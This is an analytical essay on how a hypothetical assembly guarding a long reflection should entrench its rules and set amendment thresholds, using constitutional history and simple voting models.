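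This objection has particular force here, because a long reflection exists so that people can disagree in good faith for a long time. Kis replies that precommitment doesn't have to guard against madness. Sane people can bind themselves to a procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to let correct decisions through, and they can often judge this without knowing what the correct decision is. A doctor who doesn't know whether a drug works can still see that a trial is worse if the manufacturer may hide the results. Similarly, founders who don't know whether humanity should settle the galaxy can tell that an assembly will miss more of its mistakes if critics may not speak. But Kis's reply doesn't justify entrenching the founders' opinions about substance. Delay would defeat a panic but not 55 shipowners who want the same thing year after year, and it seems rash to rely on everybody's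 public spirit when the act is irreversible.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg (2007), in *Democracy and Legal Change*, argues that wanting to change a basic law is usually not a weakness, and that revising laws is something democracies do well. She thinks entrenchment encourages citizens to regard their rules and founders as infallible, may slow moral progress, and at best moves the power to make changes from legislatures to courts. Since ancient Athens, the rules people have entrenched have often been narrowly self-interested or plainly unjust. The founders of the United States barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress stop the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment, ratified by a handful of states, that would have forbidden any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. If enough states had ratified it, the constitution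 would have permanently protected slavery, which MacAskill uses as his example of a moral mistake.

Schwartzberg's objection is the hardest of these to answer, because a long reflection starts from the assumption that people are fallible, which she accuses entrenchers of forgetting. A society that thinks its values are probably mistaken can't consistently make them permanent, though it can protect the rules that help it find and repair mistakes.

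### A test for what to protect

A rule deserves protection from ordinary change if, after a mistaken repeal, the delegates could no longer discover the mistake or could no longer undo it. Otherwise it can stay an ordinary rule. This test is a way of keeping mistakes repairable. Schwartzberg's chapter *Fallibility and Foundations in the U.S. Constitution* opens with Tocqueville's remark that the Americans' great privilege includes the ability to make "repairable mistakes".

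The ban on space settlement should be hard to change because nobody can call the ships back once they leave. Free debate also needs protection, because without it people who noticed an error couldn't tell anyone. The order of speakers can stay easy to change, since delegates would soon notice a bad order and could fix it.

John Hart Ely, an American legal scholar, defended a similar idea in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought that judges should overrule legislatures mainly when the political process has broken down, either because those in power are keeping others from replacing them or because a majority is systematically shutting out a minority. He compared the judge to a referee, who intervenes when a team gains an unfair advantage but not because the wrong team has scored. On this view, a constitution should firmly protect voting and speech and leave most questions of substance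 to elections. *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* similarly concludes that entrenching cultural traditions or economic policy is more problematic than entrenching the democratic process and respect for individuals. Portugal's experience fits this view. Its 1976 constitution, drafted soon after a revolution, put collective ownership of the main means of production beyond amendment, and parliament removed the provision in 1989.

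Process and substance are hard to separate. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, observes that people with different ideas of democracy list different things it needs to function. Some list only elections and free speech, while others add public schooling or freedom from starvation, and they can all claim to be protecting only the process.

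Rules that look purely procedural, such as those for setting the agenda, also favour some outcomes over others. Suppose 35 delegates like the full ban best, then a rule that allows unmanned probes, then open settlement. Another 33 prefer probes, then settlement, then the ban. The remaining 32 prefer settlement, then the ban, then probes, because they fear that a few rich countries would use probes to claim the best stars. If the assembly compares two options at a time, the ban beats probes by 67 to 33, probes beat settlement by 68 to 32, and settlement beats the ban by 65 to 35. If the delegates always vote honestly, and the winner of the first vote faces the remaining option, the option held back until the last vote will win. A chair who sets the order of votes can therefore decide whether humanity settles the stars without breaking any rules.

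Membership has the same effect. If seats go by population, India and China together get about 35 of the 100, enough to block any amendment that needs two thirds. If every country has equal weight, they have almost no influence. Neither arrangement is neutral, and the founders have to choose one.

This is a bigger problem for Ely's distinction than for the test, because a rule can pass the test without being neutral, as long as it leaves the losers able to see what happened, say so and reopen the question. So the founders could protect the right of, say, any 20 delegates to demand a fresh vote in a different order, but they shouldn't protect one particular order of voting. Similarly, they should protect the seats and votes that delegates already have against anyone who would remove or swamp them, but not one particular formula for sharing out seats.

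The test also applies to more than procedural rules. A later majority can't bring back a minority that an earlier one killed, so the rule against killing belongs among those hardest to change, even if every victim had a vote and a fair hearing.

### Different hurdles for different rules

The founders could still make every rule equally hard to amend, somewhere between easy and impossible. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, think there is a better option. They describe two kinds of constitution. One is short, abstract and rigid, like that of the United States, and the other is long, detailed and easy to amend, like those of most other countries and most American states. If every rule is rigid, frustrated politicians may pressure the judges or discard the constitution altogether, but if every rule is flexible, whoever wins an election can rewrite the rules of the next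 one. In Hungary in 2010, the Fidesz party won a majority of the votes but more than two thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. It cut the powers of the Constitutional Court and then replaced the whole constitution.

In a tiered design, most provisions are fairly easy to change and a few are much harder. Canada has five tiers. An ordinary amendment needs both houses of Parliament and two thirds of the provinces that together contain at least half the population. Changing the monarchy or the composition of the Supreme Court needs every province, while a change that concerns only some provinces needs consent only from those provinces. The two lowest tiers let Parliament, or a single province, change some of its own arrangements by passing a law. In Ghana, Parliament can amend most articles by approving the change twice with two thirds of the votes, but changing fundamental rights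 also takes a referendum with at least 40% turnout and the support of three quarters of voters.

The constitutions of Canada and Ghana list the subjects they protect. Ecuador's sorts amendments by their effect. An amendment that restricts rights or changes the amendment procedure needs a constituent assembly, a body convened to write constitutional law. One that alters the "fundamental structure" of the state needs a vote in the legislature and a referendum. Two thirds of the National Assembly can pass the rest, and the Constitutional Court decides which route each proposal has to take. Sorting by effect makes it harder for a faction to avoid the stricter procedures by amending a related article. But somebody has to judge the effect, and a faction can try to win over the judges. In 2014 the court ruled that the National Assembly could abolish presidential term limits by the easiest route,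 and the National Assembly did so the following year.

Dixon and Landau also point out that a president who wants a third term usually has to change the text, because no judge can easily read "two terms" as "three". The founders of the assembly could get similar precision by stating effects in numbers where possible. For instance, the highest tier could apply to any amendment that changes how many votes a delegate casts. A faction would find that much harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "fundamental structure".

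They also find something like tiers in American law. The federal constitution sets a minimum of individual rights that is very hard to change, and the states can add to it through constitutions that are much easier to amend. The assembly could treat its ban as a minimum of this kind. Any 51 delegates could forbid more launches than the ban does, and any 51 could later lift the extra restriction, but permitting what the ban forbids would require the highest tier. If the extra restriction were harder to lift than to impose, any frightened majority could tighten the rules for good.

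### Clauses that nobody may change

Some founders declare a provision unamendable instead of only making it hard to amend, and this has become common. Yaniv Roznai reports in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) that about 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 contained such a clause. The share rose to 27% of those adopted from 1945 to 1988 and to more than half of those adopted from 1989 to 2013.

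The best-known unamendable clause is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949. It protects the principle of human dignity, the federal system, and what *German Constitutionalism* lists as the essential principles of the political order, such as democracy, the rule of law and the separation of powers. The drafters had seen the Weimar Republic become a dictatorship partly by legal means. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Schwartzberg acknowledges in *Protecting Democracy and Dignity in Postwar Germany* that after this it can seem "perhaps even inhumane" to reject entrenchment. But stormtroopers were in the building during the vote and the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, so it's doubtful that an unamendable clause would have stopped it.

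*Self-protection mechanisms of the Basic Law*, published by the Katholische Akademie in Bayern, reports that the Constitutional Court has not found any amendment in breach of the German clause in 75 years. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment on wiretapping by five votes to three, with the dissenters holding that it went too far. The clause may have deterred bad proposals, there may have been few to deter, or the judges may have read it narrowly, and we can't tell which from 75 years of stable democracy.

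The American clause on the Senate has held. Under Article V, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, so a change is possible in theory, but no state has a reason to agree. A column in Jewish World Review describes how the small states walked out of the convention, won equal seats and then demanded this clause to stop the larger states from later amending those seats away. *The Contradictions of James Madison and, Therefore, of American Constitutionalism* recounts that Madison considered the arrangement an evil. The clause is a clear case of Seip's rule about binding others. Its effect has grown even though its wording has not changed. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790, and California now has more than 65 times as many as Wyoming.

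Elsewhere such clauses have failed when powerful people opposed them. The Honduran constitution made its limit of one presidential term unamendable, but judges set the limit aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. El Salvador also made its term limits unamendable. In 2021 judges recently installed by President Nayib Bukele's allies cleared him to run again, and in 2025 the legislature abolished the limits. The record is too mixed to show that unamendable clauses work in general. They seem to hold when a strong group gains from them, as the small American states do, and to fail when the ruler controls the institutions meant to protect them. Dixon and Landau are modestly hopeful about tiered rules as a "speed bump", and that view seems about right for unamendable clauses too.

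What founders choose to make permanent is at least as worrying for a long reflection. Among Dixon and Landau's examples, Algeria and Iran bar any amendment to Islam's status as the state religion, while Benin and Turkey bar any amendment to the state's secular character. If there is a correct answer to how a state should treat religion, some of these countries have ruled it out for good. Albert (2013), in *The Expressive Function of Constitutional Amendment Rules*, argues that amendment rules also express a country's deepest values by showing what it ranks highest. That may help a country that wants to unite around its values, but it is a drawback in a reflection, because delegates who grow up with a permanent clause learn that the matter is closed.

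Unamendable clauses also fail the test, because people who notice that such a clause is mistaken have no lawful way to undo it. Even Germany's Basic Law allows the German people, under Article 146, to replace it with a new constitution that they freely adopt. Citizens have also always been able to overthrow a constitution by force. If the founders handed enforcement to automated armies or treaty bots, citizens might lose that option, and an unamendable clause would for the first time be permanent in practice. Ord's softer version, in which a rule is very hard but never impossible to change, therefore suits the assembly better, even for the ban itself.

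### Sorting the assembly's rules

With three tiers and no unamendable clauses, the rulebook might look like this. The number of votes for each tier is a separate matter.

| Rule | If the delegates dropped or weakened it by mistake | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| No craft may take people, or machinery that can build a settlement, out of the solar system | Nobody could call the craft back | Highest |
| Delegates keep their seats, their votes and their freedom to criticise | Those who noticed the error would have no vote or no voice | Highest |
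| The amendment rule and the exit rule | A bare majority could change or end everything else | Highest |
| Inspections take place, and the assembly can dismiss the inspectors | A secret shipyard could go unseen, or the inspectors could become the rulers | Highest |
| How new delegates gain seats | The balance of votes would shift, but slowly | Middle |
| What the inspectors may search | Some evasion or abuse until the delegates corrected it | Middle |
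| Licences for individual probes, budgets, the order of speakers | Waste and annoyance | Ordinary |

The ban is now split in two, so the highest tier protects only the part that matters and 51 delegates can license a probe. In the careless version, even sending out a probe required a vote at the highest threshold. The wording includes machinery because the first settlers' ships may have nobody on board. A faction could still lie about the cargo, so the split depends on reliable inspection before launch.

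The middle tier is safe for admitting new seats only if new delegates must wait before they can vote on amendments. With a ten-year wait, the 55 shipowners who seated their friends would still be short of two thirds for a decade, and everybody else would have time to see what they were doing. This rule would slow packing but not prevent it, since a patient faction could wait. Without the waiting period, admission would have to move to the highest tier, and the assembly might then be unable to admit people the founders had wrongly left out.

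Protection against killing is missing from the table because it is the hardest rule to place. It belongs in the highest tier for everyone whom the founders recognise as a person. But the founders may be wrong about who counts, as slaveholders were, and delegates may come to think it should cover some animals or AI systems. If 51 delegates can extend the protection or withdraw an extension, a mistaken withdrawal could cause deaths that nobody can undo. If extending it is easy and withdrawing an extension is hard, a passing majority could make a mistaken extension nearly permanent. One option is to let 51 delegates extend the protection but require the middle tier, with a long delay, to withdraw an extension. This accepts some risk of a mistaken extension to reduce the risk of mistaken killing.

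## Setting the majority needed for an amendment

The founders have sorted their rules into three tiers but haven't said how many votes it takes to amend a rule in each. A bare majority could remove a rule if amendments needed only 51 of the 100 delegates, and a single delegate could preserve it indefinitely if they needed all 100. The best threshold between these extremes depends a good deal on how independently the delegates think and how many of them a faction already controls.

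### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. Other people may pass measures that hurt this person, and Buchanan and Tullock call the expected damage "external costs". These fall as the required number of votes rises, and reach zero at unanimity, when everybody has a veto. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort when more people must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected damage and this time and effort.

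The cost of agreeing rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the required majority grows. If an amendment needs 60 of 100 votes and one delegate demands a new harbour in return for a yes, the others can ask somebody else. If it needs all 100, they can't, so delegates gain by holding out, and the most unreasonable get the most. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that people never manage to strike, so the cost of unanimity might approach infinity in a large group. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, notes that if these were the only costs, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule.

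The balance differs between subjects, which is an economic argument for tiers. Where a collective decision could take away somebody's property, Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want something close to unanimity. Their example is a zoning board that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot. They expect people to accept a smaller majority for ordinary public services, because a bad decision does less harm.

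It fits a long reflection imperfectly, because unanimity removes external costs only for people who have a vote. A hundred delegates could agree unanimously to send out the ships, and everybody born afterwards would bear the consequences. That is a reason to require a larger majority for lifting the ban than the delegates would choose for their own sakes. People not yet born also suffer when delegates fail to correct a bad rule, but a later assembly can still lift a ban that has lasted too long.

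### Sixty-four votes, and the problem of cycles

Majority votes can also cycle. In the assembly's three-way choice, the ban beat probes, probes beat settlement, and settlement beat the ban. If 51 votes are enough, a majority can replace any of the three options with another.

*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff, *Econometrica*, 1988) showed that, under certain conditions, if a policy needs 64% of the vote to replace another, there is always at least one policy that no rival can beat. One such policy is the average of the voters' preferred policies.

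Each delegate can be represented by a point on a map that marks their favourite policy. One axis might be how much space travel to allow and the other how many inspectors to hire. Suppose the existing rule is at the average of these points, and each delegate votes for the nearer of two policies. When somebody proposes an alternative, the line halfway between it and the existing rule separates the delegates who vote for it from those who vote against it. The average is always on the existing rule's side of that line, so the alternative can win by a large margin only if a large share of the delegates can be on one side of a line while the average of all the delegates is on the other.

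If the delegates are spread evenly over a triangle, the worst even spread for two issues, that share never exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. For n issues the limit is 1 − (n/(n+1))ⁿ. This is 50% for one issue and 58% for three, and it stays below 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2% (64% when rounded up), however many issues there are.

The result requires some consensus, though not an even spread of opinion. The density of opinion has to be concave, which roughly means that there is no thinly populated middle between separate camps. The delegates in the three-way example form three hostile camps, and their cycle survives a 64% rule because even its narrowest majority has 65 votes.

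A threshold of 67 votes breaks the cycle, whatever opinions the delegates hold. A consistent delegate can agree with at most two of the three claims that make up the cycle, so 100 delegates can cast at most 200 votes for them, while three majorities of 67 would need 201. The same count for a cycle of four options gives a safe threshold of 76.

Cycles may be rarer than these examples suggest. Balasko and Cres (1997), in *The probability of condorcet cycles and super majority rules*, found that the share of all possible distributions of opinion that would produce a cycle shrinks as the required majority rises. Above about 53%, this share falls quickly towards zero as the number of options grows. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, gives a reason he calls disappointing. With so many options and such varied opinions, the group hardly ever prefers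 one option to another by the required margin. A high threshold therefore prevents cycles partly because the group can rarely agree on a change, which leaves the founders' original rules in force.

### How often good and harmful amendments would pass

A simple model can give the chance that a particular threshold will stop a harmful amendment or let a good one through, which neither argument provides. The model assumes that each of the 100 delegates votes independently, and backs a good amendment with probability 0.75 and a harmful one with probability 0.4. The number of yes votes follows the binomial distribution. If each delegate votes yes with probability p, the chance of exactly k yes votes is C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k delegates out of 100. Adding up these chances from the threshold to 100 gives the chance that the amendment passes.

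Next, suppose a faction captures 30 delegates, who always vote for its harmful amendment and against a repair. A repair is a good amendment that would correct a rule the faction likes. The other 70 delegates vote as before. With a threshold of 51 votes, the harmful amendment needs only 21 votes from those 70 delegates, but the repair needs 51.

| Chance of passing | 51 votes | 60 votes | 67 votes | 75 votes |
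|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good amendment, nobody captured | almost 100% | almost 100% | 97% | 55% |
| Harmful amendment, nobody captured | 2% | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Harmful amendment, 30 captured delegates for it | 97% | 35% | 2% | 0.003% |
| Repair, 30 captured delegates against it | 71% | 2% | 0.0004% | impossible |

When no delegates are captured, a threshold of 67 votes looks close to ideal, and raising it to 75 would lose almost half of the good amendments for no visible gain. If a faction of 30 delegates attacks a good rule, the 67-vote threshold still stops it 98% of the time, whereas with a bare majority the faction gets nearly everything it asks for. But if the faction already has the rule it wants, the same threshold protects that rule, because repairing it would take the votes of 67 of the 70 delegates outside the faction.

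Choosing the threshold carefully cannot fix this. With c captured delegates, the expected vote is 40 + 0.6c for a harmful amendment and 75 − 0.75c for a repair. Once the faction has more than about 26 seats, harmful amendments get more votes than repairs on average, so any threshold that passes most repairs passes an even larger share of harmful amendments. If the faction has only ten seats, a threshold of 57 would pass more than 99% of repairs and only about 1% of harmful amendments. Keeping factions small therefore matters more than finding the best threshold.

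The model can also be used to work out when a threshold of 75 votes might be better than 67. Suppose the assembly votes on equal numbers of good and harmful amendments, and the 30 captured delegates back all the harmful ones but treat the good ones like everybody else. The higher threshold then stops about two more of every hundred harmful amendments, but also 42 more of every hundred good ones. This is worthwhile only if passing a harmful amendment does more than about 21 times as much damage as losing a good one. A mistaken decision to let ships leave the solar system could easily be that much worse than a delay, but a mistake about the inspectors' search powers probably isn't.

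These results depend on invented probabilities, and above all on the assumption that good amendments are clearly more popular than harmful ones. If each delegate backed a good amendment with probability 0.65 instead of 0.75, it would fail about six times in ten at a threshold of 67.

### When delegates make the same mistake

The model's other large assumption is that delegates vote independently. Real delegates belong to parties, read the same news and perhaps consult the same AI adviser, so they will often be wrong together. Suppose the delegates vote in ten blocs of ten, and each bloc has the same probabilities of voting for good and harmful amendments as a single delegate had before. The assembly then has only as much protection from chance as a committee of ten, and a threshold of 67 votes requires seven blocs. Good amendments pass 78% of the time instead of 97%, and harmful ones pass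 about 5% of the time even though no delegates have been captured.

A scare that affects all the delegates at once is worse. Suppose a panic occurs in one year in ten, and each delegate then backs the harmful amendment with probability 0.75, compared with about 0.36 in other years. The average is still 0.4, as in the original model. But the chance that the amendment passes at 67 votes in a randomly chosen year rises from less than one in ten million, with independent delegates, to almost 10%. Raising the threshold to 75 only lowers the chance to about 5.5%.

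Supermajority requirements are very good at filtering out scattered errors but much weaker against shared ones. This matters for a long reflection, which exists largely because people share moral blind spots. If nine in ten delegates see nothing wrong with an amendment, only a near-unanimity requirement would stop it.

### Who counts towards the total

A two-thirds requirement is incomplete unless the founders specify two thirds of whom. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 shows why this matters. The Weimar constitution allowed an amendment if two thirds of the Reichstag's members attended and two thirds of those present voted for it. The Reichstag had 647 seats, so 432 members had to attend, and Hitler's coalition held only 340 seats. If the 120 Social Democrats and 81 Communists had all stayed away, 15 more absences would have prevented a quorum.

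The government manipulated both the total number of seats and the attendance count. It kept out all the Communists, and the Reichstag's president, Hermann Göring, left their 81 seats out of the total. That lowered the two-thirds threshold from 432 to 378, so the coalition needed 38 votes from other parties instead of 92. The Reichstag also changed its rules of procedure to count deputies who stayed away without an accepted excuse as present, which made a boycott useless. The government turned out not to need these changes, because the Catholic Centre Party and the smaller parties gave way under pressure and the act received 444 votes, more than two thirds of the full 647. But the changes show that a faction short of votes can manipulate the total instead.

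A rule like Weimar's is easy to exploit even without arrests, because 45 delegates could amend the ban if only 67 of the assembly's 100 attended. Belgium still uses such a rule for the final vote on an amendment, according to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, a chapter by the political scientist George Tsebelis, so two thirds of two thirds of the members, or about 44%, can in principle be enough. The founders can prevent this by requiring 67 votes out of all 100 seats, however many delegates attend. Jailing an opponent then gains a faction nothing, because an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

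The drawback is that opponents can defeat an amendment by not voting, without having to argue against it. In South Korea in 2018, the president proposed letting future presidents serve two four-year terms instead of one five-year term. Only 114 of 288 legislators voted, so the proposal could not have reached two thirds even if they had all supported it. This drawback seems acceptable for the assembly, since the delegates can vote again. The assembly would also need substitutes ready to fill empty seats, because otherwise a disaster that killed 34 delegates would make every rule at the highest tier unamendable.

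A faction of AI systems or digital people could also increase the total by copying itself, so the founders should assign each vote to a seat rather than to the mind that fills it. A delegate who made a thousand copies would still have one vote, and the copies would have to decide among themselves how to cast it.

That leaves open how many seats each country gets. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a note they describe as unfinished, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider what would follow if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do more or less any intellectual work) turned into a world government. They tentatively conclude that the countries running the project should have fixed and weighted votes. They want fixed votes because a country could otherwise seize power by growing its population, either by creating digital citizens or by raising biological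 ones with artificial wombs and robot carers. If seats in the assembly followed population, a country with 5% of the world's people could reach 77% by doubling its numbers six times while nobody else grew. They want weighted votes because equal votes would give about a hundred small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, which would be unlikely to join on those terms.

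MacAskill and Hadshar admit that the two ideas conflict. Weights that match population on the first day could be wildly disproportionate after a century, but updating them gives countries a reason to grow. They regard this as one more reason to make the first arrangement temporary. A commenter on the note, Ebenezer Dukakis, points out that fixing each country's vote moves the competition to grow inside the country, since the domestic faction that grows fastest could take over the national government and its votes. The founders would have to protect elections within countries from copying as well, which would give the assembly a say in matters that countries usually decide for themselves.

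They would also limit the project to democracies. In a survey they cite, 64% of people across 24 countries said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. They add that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases moral diversity by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from there to the whole world adds only one or two. This calculation measures diversity by the number of people represented. But a billion excluded people may hold moral ideas that hardly anybody inside the coalition holds, and a reflection meant to find its own mistakes needs those ideas more than a government does.

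MacAskill and Hadshar also offer a simple estimate of how much safety comes from sharing control. They suppose that the leader of a democratic country has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four such leaders would have to act together, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. They call the model very simplified, and it assumes that the four leaders' intentions are independent. Dukakis gives a reason to doubt this assumption. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so one political movement could win power in several countries in the same decade.

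A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of an authoritarian wave, in which each leader has a 65% chance of turning, and that otherwise the chance is 15%. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all four turn rises to about 1.8%, more than eleven times the original estimate. A dictatorship that begins in one country and puts pressure on its allies would raise it further. Requiring all four to agree also makes repairs easier to block, as any high threshold does. Even if the leaders are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one is a would-be autocrat, who could veto every repair.

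### Whether written hurdles slow real constitutions

How hard a constitution is to amend depends only partly on the written threshold. In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, the legal scholar Richard Albert counts roughly 12,000 attempts to amend the US Constitution, of which 27 succeeded, or about 0.2%. Yet under the same rule, Americans ratified four amendments in less than a decade during the Progressive Era, a century ago, and some members of Congress thought the process so easy that they proposed making it harder. Albert attributes the increased difficulty mainly to division between the parties, and partly to habit, since people who believe amendment is impossible stop trying.

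He also cites the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon, who argues that the growth in the number of states has made the same three-quarters requirement harder to meet. She estimates that winning over 38 of today's 50 states is considerably harder than winning over 10 of the original 13 was, and that an equivalent rule today would require only about 62%. That is plausible if every extra legislature makes a campaign harder, but the binomial model gives mixed results. If each state independently ratifies with probability 0.7, the chance of success falls from 42% with 13 states to 22% with 50. If the probability is 0.8, the chance rises from 75% to 81%. Adding voters makes the result depend less on luck, which hurts amendments whose support is below the threshold and helps those whose support is above it. If an assembly grows from 100 delegates to 500, the effect of its two-thirds rule will probably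 change a little, even if the rule itself stays the same.

Comparisons between countries have given conflicting results. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), found that the amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", a shared attitude to whether amending is desirable. They measure this culture by how often a country amended its previous constitution. In their data, countries with higher voting thresholds amended more often. The only feature of the procedure that worked as expected was the number of separate bodies that had to approve.

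Tsebelis (2025) disputes this in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, a chapter of his book on amendment rules. He sees no reason why decisions about today's constitution should follow the pace of change under an older one. He also finds that most democracies kept much the same amendment rule when they replaced their constitution, so a steady pace of amendment may reflect the steady rule rather than a culture. Finally, he argues that including the past rate in the calculation hides the influence of everything else. To demonstrate this, he applied Ginsburg and Melton's method to artificial data in which one institutional feature had a true effect of 0.8. With 100 artificial countries, the method estimated that effect at only 0.1 and exaggerated the influence of the past rate. This shows that the method can hide a real effect, but not that it did so in their study.

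Tsebelis compared 103 democracies and found that countries with strict rules reliably have few amendments, while those with loose rules may have many or few. The pattern was clearer for important amendments than for minor ones. In *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*, Blake, Cozza and colleagues also find that strict rules lower the number of amendments, but that political trust, civic activism and membership of groups can offset the effect. Later comparisons of 57 democracies found that countries with low trust reliably have few amendments, while those with high trust may have many or few.

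A written threshold therefore probably limits change without causing it. A high threshold can make amendments rare, but a low one won't ensure that the delegates correct a mistake. None of these studies measures whether the amendments were good, so they don't show how many of the blocked ones deserved to fail.

Requiring too large a majority can also lead people to bypass the amendment rules. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state legislature to approve an amendment, and Rhode Island didn't send delegates to the convention of 1787. The convention therefore wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, through special conventions rather than their legislatures. Most people now think this turned out well, but a less public-spirited group in the assembly could use the same argument,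 that the old rules are impossible to meet and necessity excuses a new procedure.

### Delay and second votes

The founders could require an amendment to pass two votes at the same threshold instead of raising the threshold. In the assembly where a panic occurs one year in ten, a harmful amendment that needs 67 votes passes almost 10% of the time. If it needs 67 votes again ten years later, and panics in the two years are unrelated, the chance falls to about 1%, while a good amendment still passes both votes about 95% of the time. Raising the threshold to 75 is a much worse defense against panics, since the harmful amendment would still pass 5.5% of the time and the good one would pass only 55% of the time.

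Requiring a second vote helps less against a faction that persists from one vote to the next. Under a bare majority, the faction with 30 captured delegates would pass its harmful amendment twice in a row 94% of the time, compared with 97% for a single vote. The founders therefore need the higher threshold as well.

Persistence is a greater danger over centuries than in ordinary politics. If an amendment needs 67 votes, that faction has a 2% chance of passing it on any one attempt. If it brings the amendment back every year for fifty years, and the free delegates decide afresh each time, its chance of winning at least once is 63%. Real factions do try again, as they did in the Czech Republic, where an amendment on the right to use firearms in defence of the state fell seven votes short of the three-fifths majority it needed in the Senate. A second attempt to put gun rights in the constitution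 passed in 2021, after two rounds of Senate elections had cut its main opponents from 25 seats to three.

Two changes would nearly remove this advantage in the assembly. An amendment would need 67 votes twice, ten years apart, and one that failed could not return for ten years. The faction would then get five attempts in fifty years of first votes, and its chance of ever succeeding would drop to about 0.2%. Good amendments would also have to wait ten years between votes, even if they had just missed 67 the first time. This delay would be a serious problem for any rule that the delegates might need to change in an emergency.

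Repetition can make things worse when a committee has to keep voting until one option wins a supermajority. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek 2012) analyses this case with two options, where each round of delay harms everyone. Under simple majority rule, the voter in the middle of the range of opinion decides. A supermajority requirement shifts power to voters with more extreme views, who care enough to hold out until the others give in. Kwiek does not see this as entirely bad, since simple majority rule ignores how strongly people feel, but in a long reflection it would reward fanatics. The assembly's amendments avoid the worst of this problem because the old rule stays in force when a vote fails, so the delegates needn't keep voting. A simple majority is safer for decisions they can't leave unmade, such as choosing a chief inspector.

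Several countries hold an election between the two votes, so that voters can replace those who cast the first. In *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, Tsebelis describes how this worked in Greece, where one parliament must approve an amendment by a simple majority and the next by three fifths, or the other way round. A left-wing government began a revision before the 2019 election, and the right-wing majority elected that year dropped several of its proposals, including the separation of church and state. In Belgium, a coalition passed the first vote on a set of reforms in 1965, but lost its two-thirds majority at the election and had to set them aside. A later government completed them in 1970, after two years of bargaining with its opponents. In both cases only proposals with support across party lines survived, as a supporter of delay would hope.

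Belgium also shows how a required delay can fail. For the parliament elected in 2010, politicians added a temporary provision that let them amend the constitution on a long list of subjects without the usual election in between. Two thirds of each house still had to agree, and the reforms were probably no worse for skipping the election, but they had set the safeguard aside when it was inconvenient. The assembly's ten-year wait would therefore need to be as hard to change as the rule it protects.

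For the ordinary tier, 51 votes is enough. The middle tier could require 60 of the 100 seats after a year's notice. While no faction is large, that would let nearly every good amendment pass, and the delegates could usually recover from the bad ones that also pass. The highest tier could require 67 of all 100 seats in two votes ten years apart, with a ten-year wait after any failure. Tightening the ban needs only 51 votes, so the long wait applies only to loosening it.

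Even so, 30 captured delegates could block 98% of repairs in the middle tier and practically all of them in the highest. If a bad rule suits them, the others need a way to remove it without winning so many votes. For example, the rule could have an expiry date, so that its defenders would have to win the majority needed to keep it.

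## Protecting the amendment rule itself

Lifting the assembly's ban on settlement takes 67 votes in each of two ballots ten years apart. Suppose the founders put that requirement into a clause but forget to protect the clause itself. The clause then counts as an ordinary rule, which 51 delegates can change, so 51 votes are effectively enough to lift the ban. The 55 shipowners, who were 12 votes short of an exemption, can vote on Monday to replace the requirement with a simple majority and on Tuesday to exempt their ships.

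Californians used a gap like this in 2000. School bond and tax measures needed two thirds of the votes cast, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. As Barberà and Jackson (2004) recount in *Choosing How to Choose*, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% and passed with 53.4%, too few votes to approve a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

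The remedy is double entrenchment, which means that changing the entrenching clause requires the same procedure as changing the rule it protects. The assembly could do this with one sentence requiring two ballots of 67 votes for any change to that requirement as well. If the entrenching clause isn't protected in this way, lawyers call the rule singly entrenched.

### New Zealand's unprotected clause

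New Zealand has had single entrenchment since 1956. Section 268 of its Electoral Act protects six provisions about elections, including those on the length of Parliament's term, the voting age and the method of voting. Changing any of them takes three quarters of the House of Representatives or a majority in a national referendum. But section 268 isn't one of the six, so on a literal reading a bare majority could repeal it and then extend Parliament's term.

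The omission was deliberate. Parliament passed the original section unanimously, at a time when the orthodox view was that no Parliament could bind a later one. According to *Does Content Count?* (Oakley, 2024), the section's supporters expected it to have only moral and political force. They left it singly entrenched so that no court would have to rule on the matter if a later Parliament repealed it.

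Later Parliaments have obeyed it anyway. In 1975 the Speaker ruled that a change to how officials set the size of electoral districts had failed because it won only a simple majority. Governments that wanted a four-year term put the question to voters in 1967 and 1990, and lost both times. This is good evidence that a singly entrenched rule can last, though those governments could lawfully seek the longer term by referendum, and none of them seems to have wanted it badly enough to break with custom.

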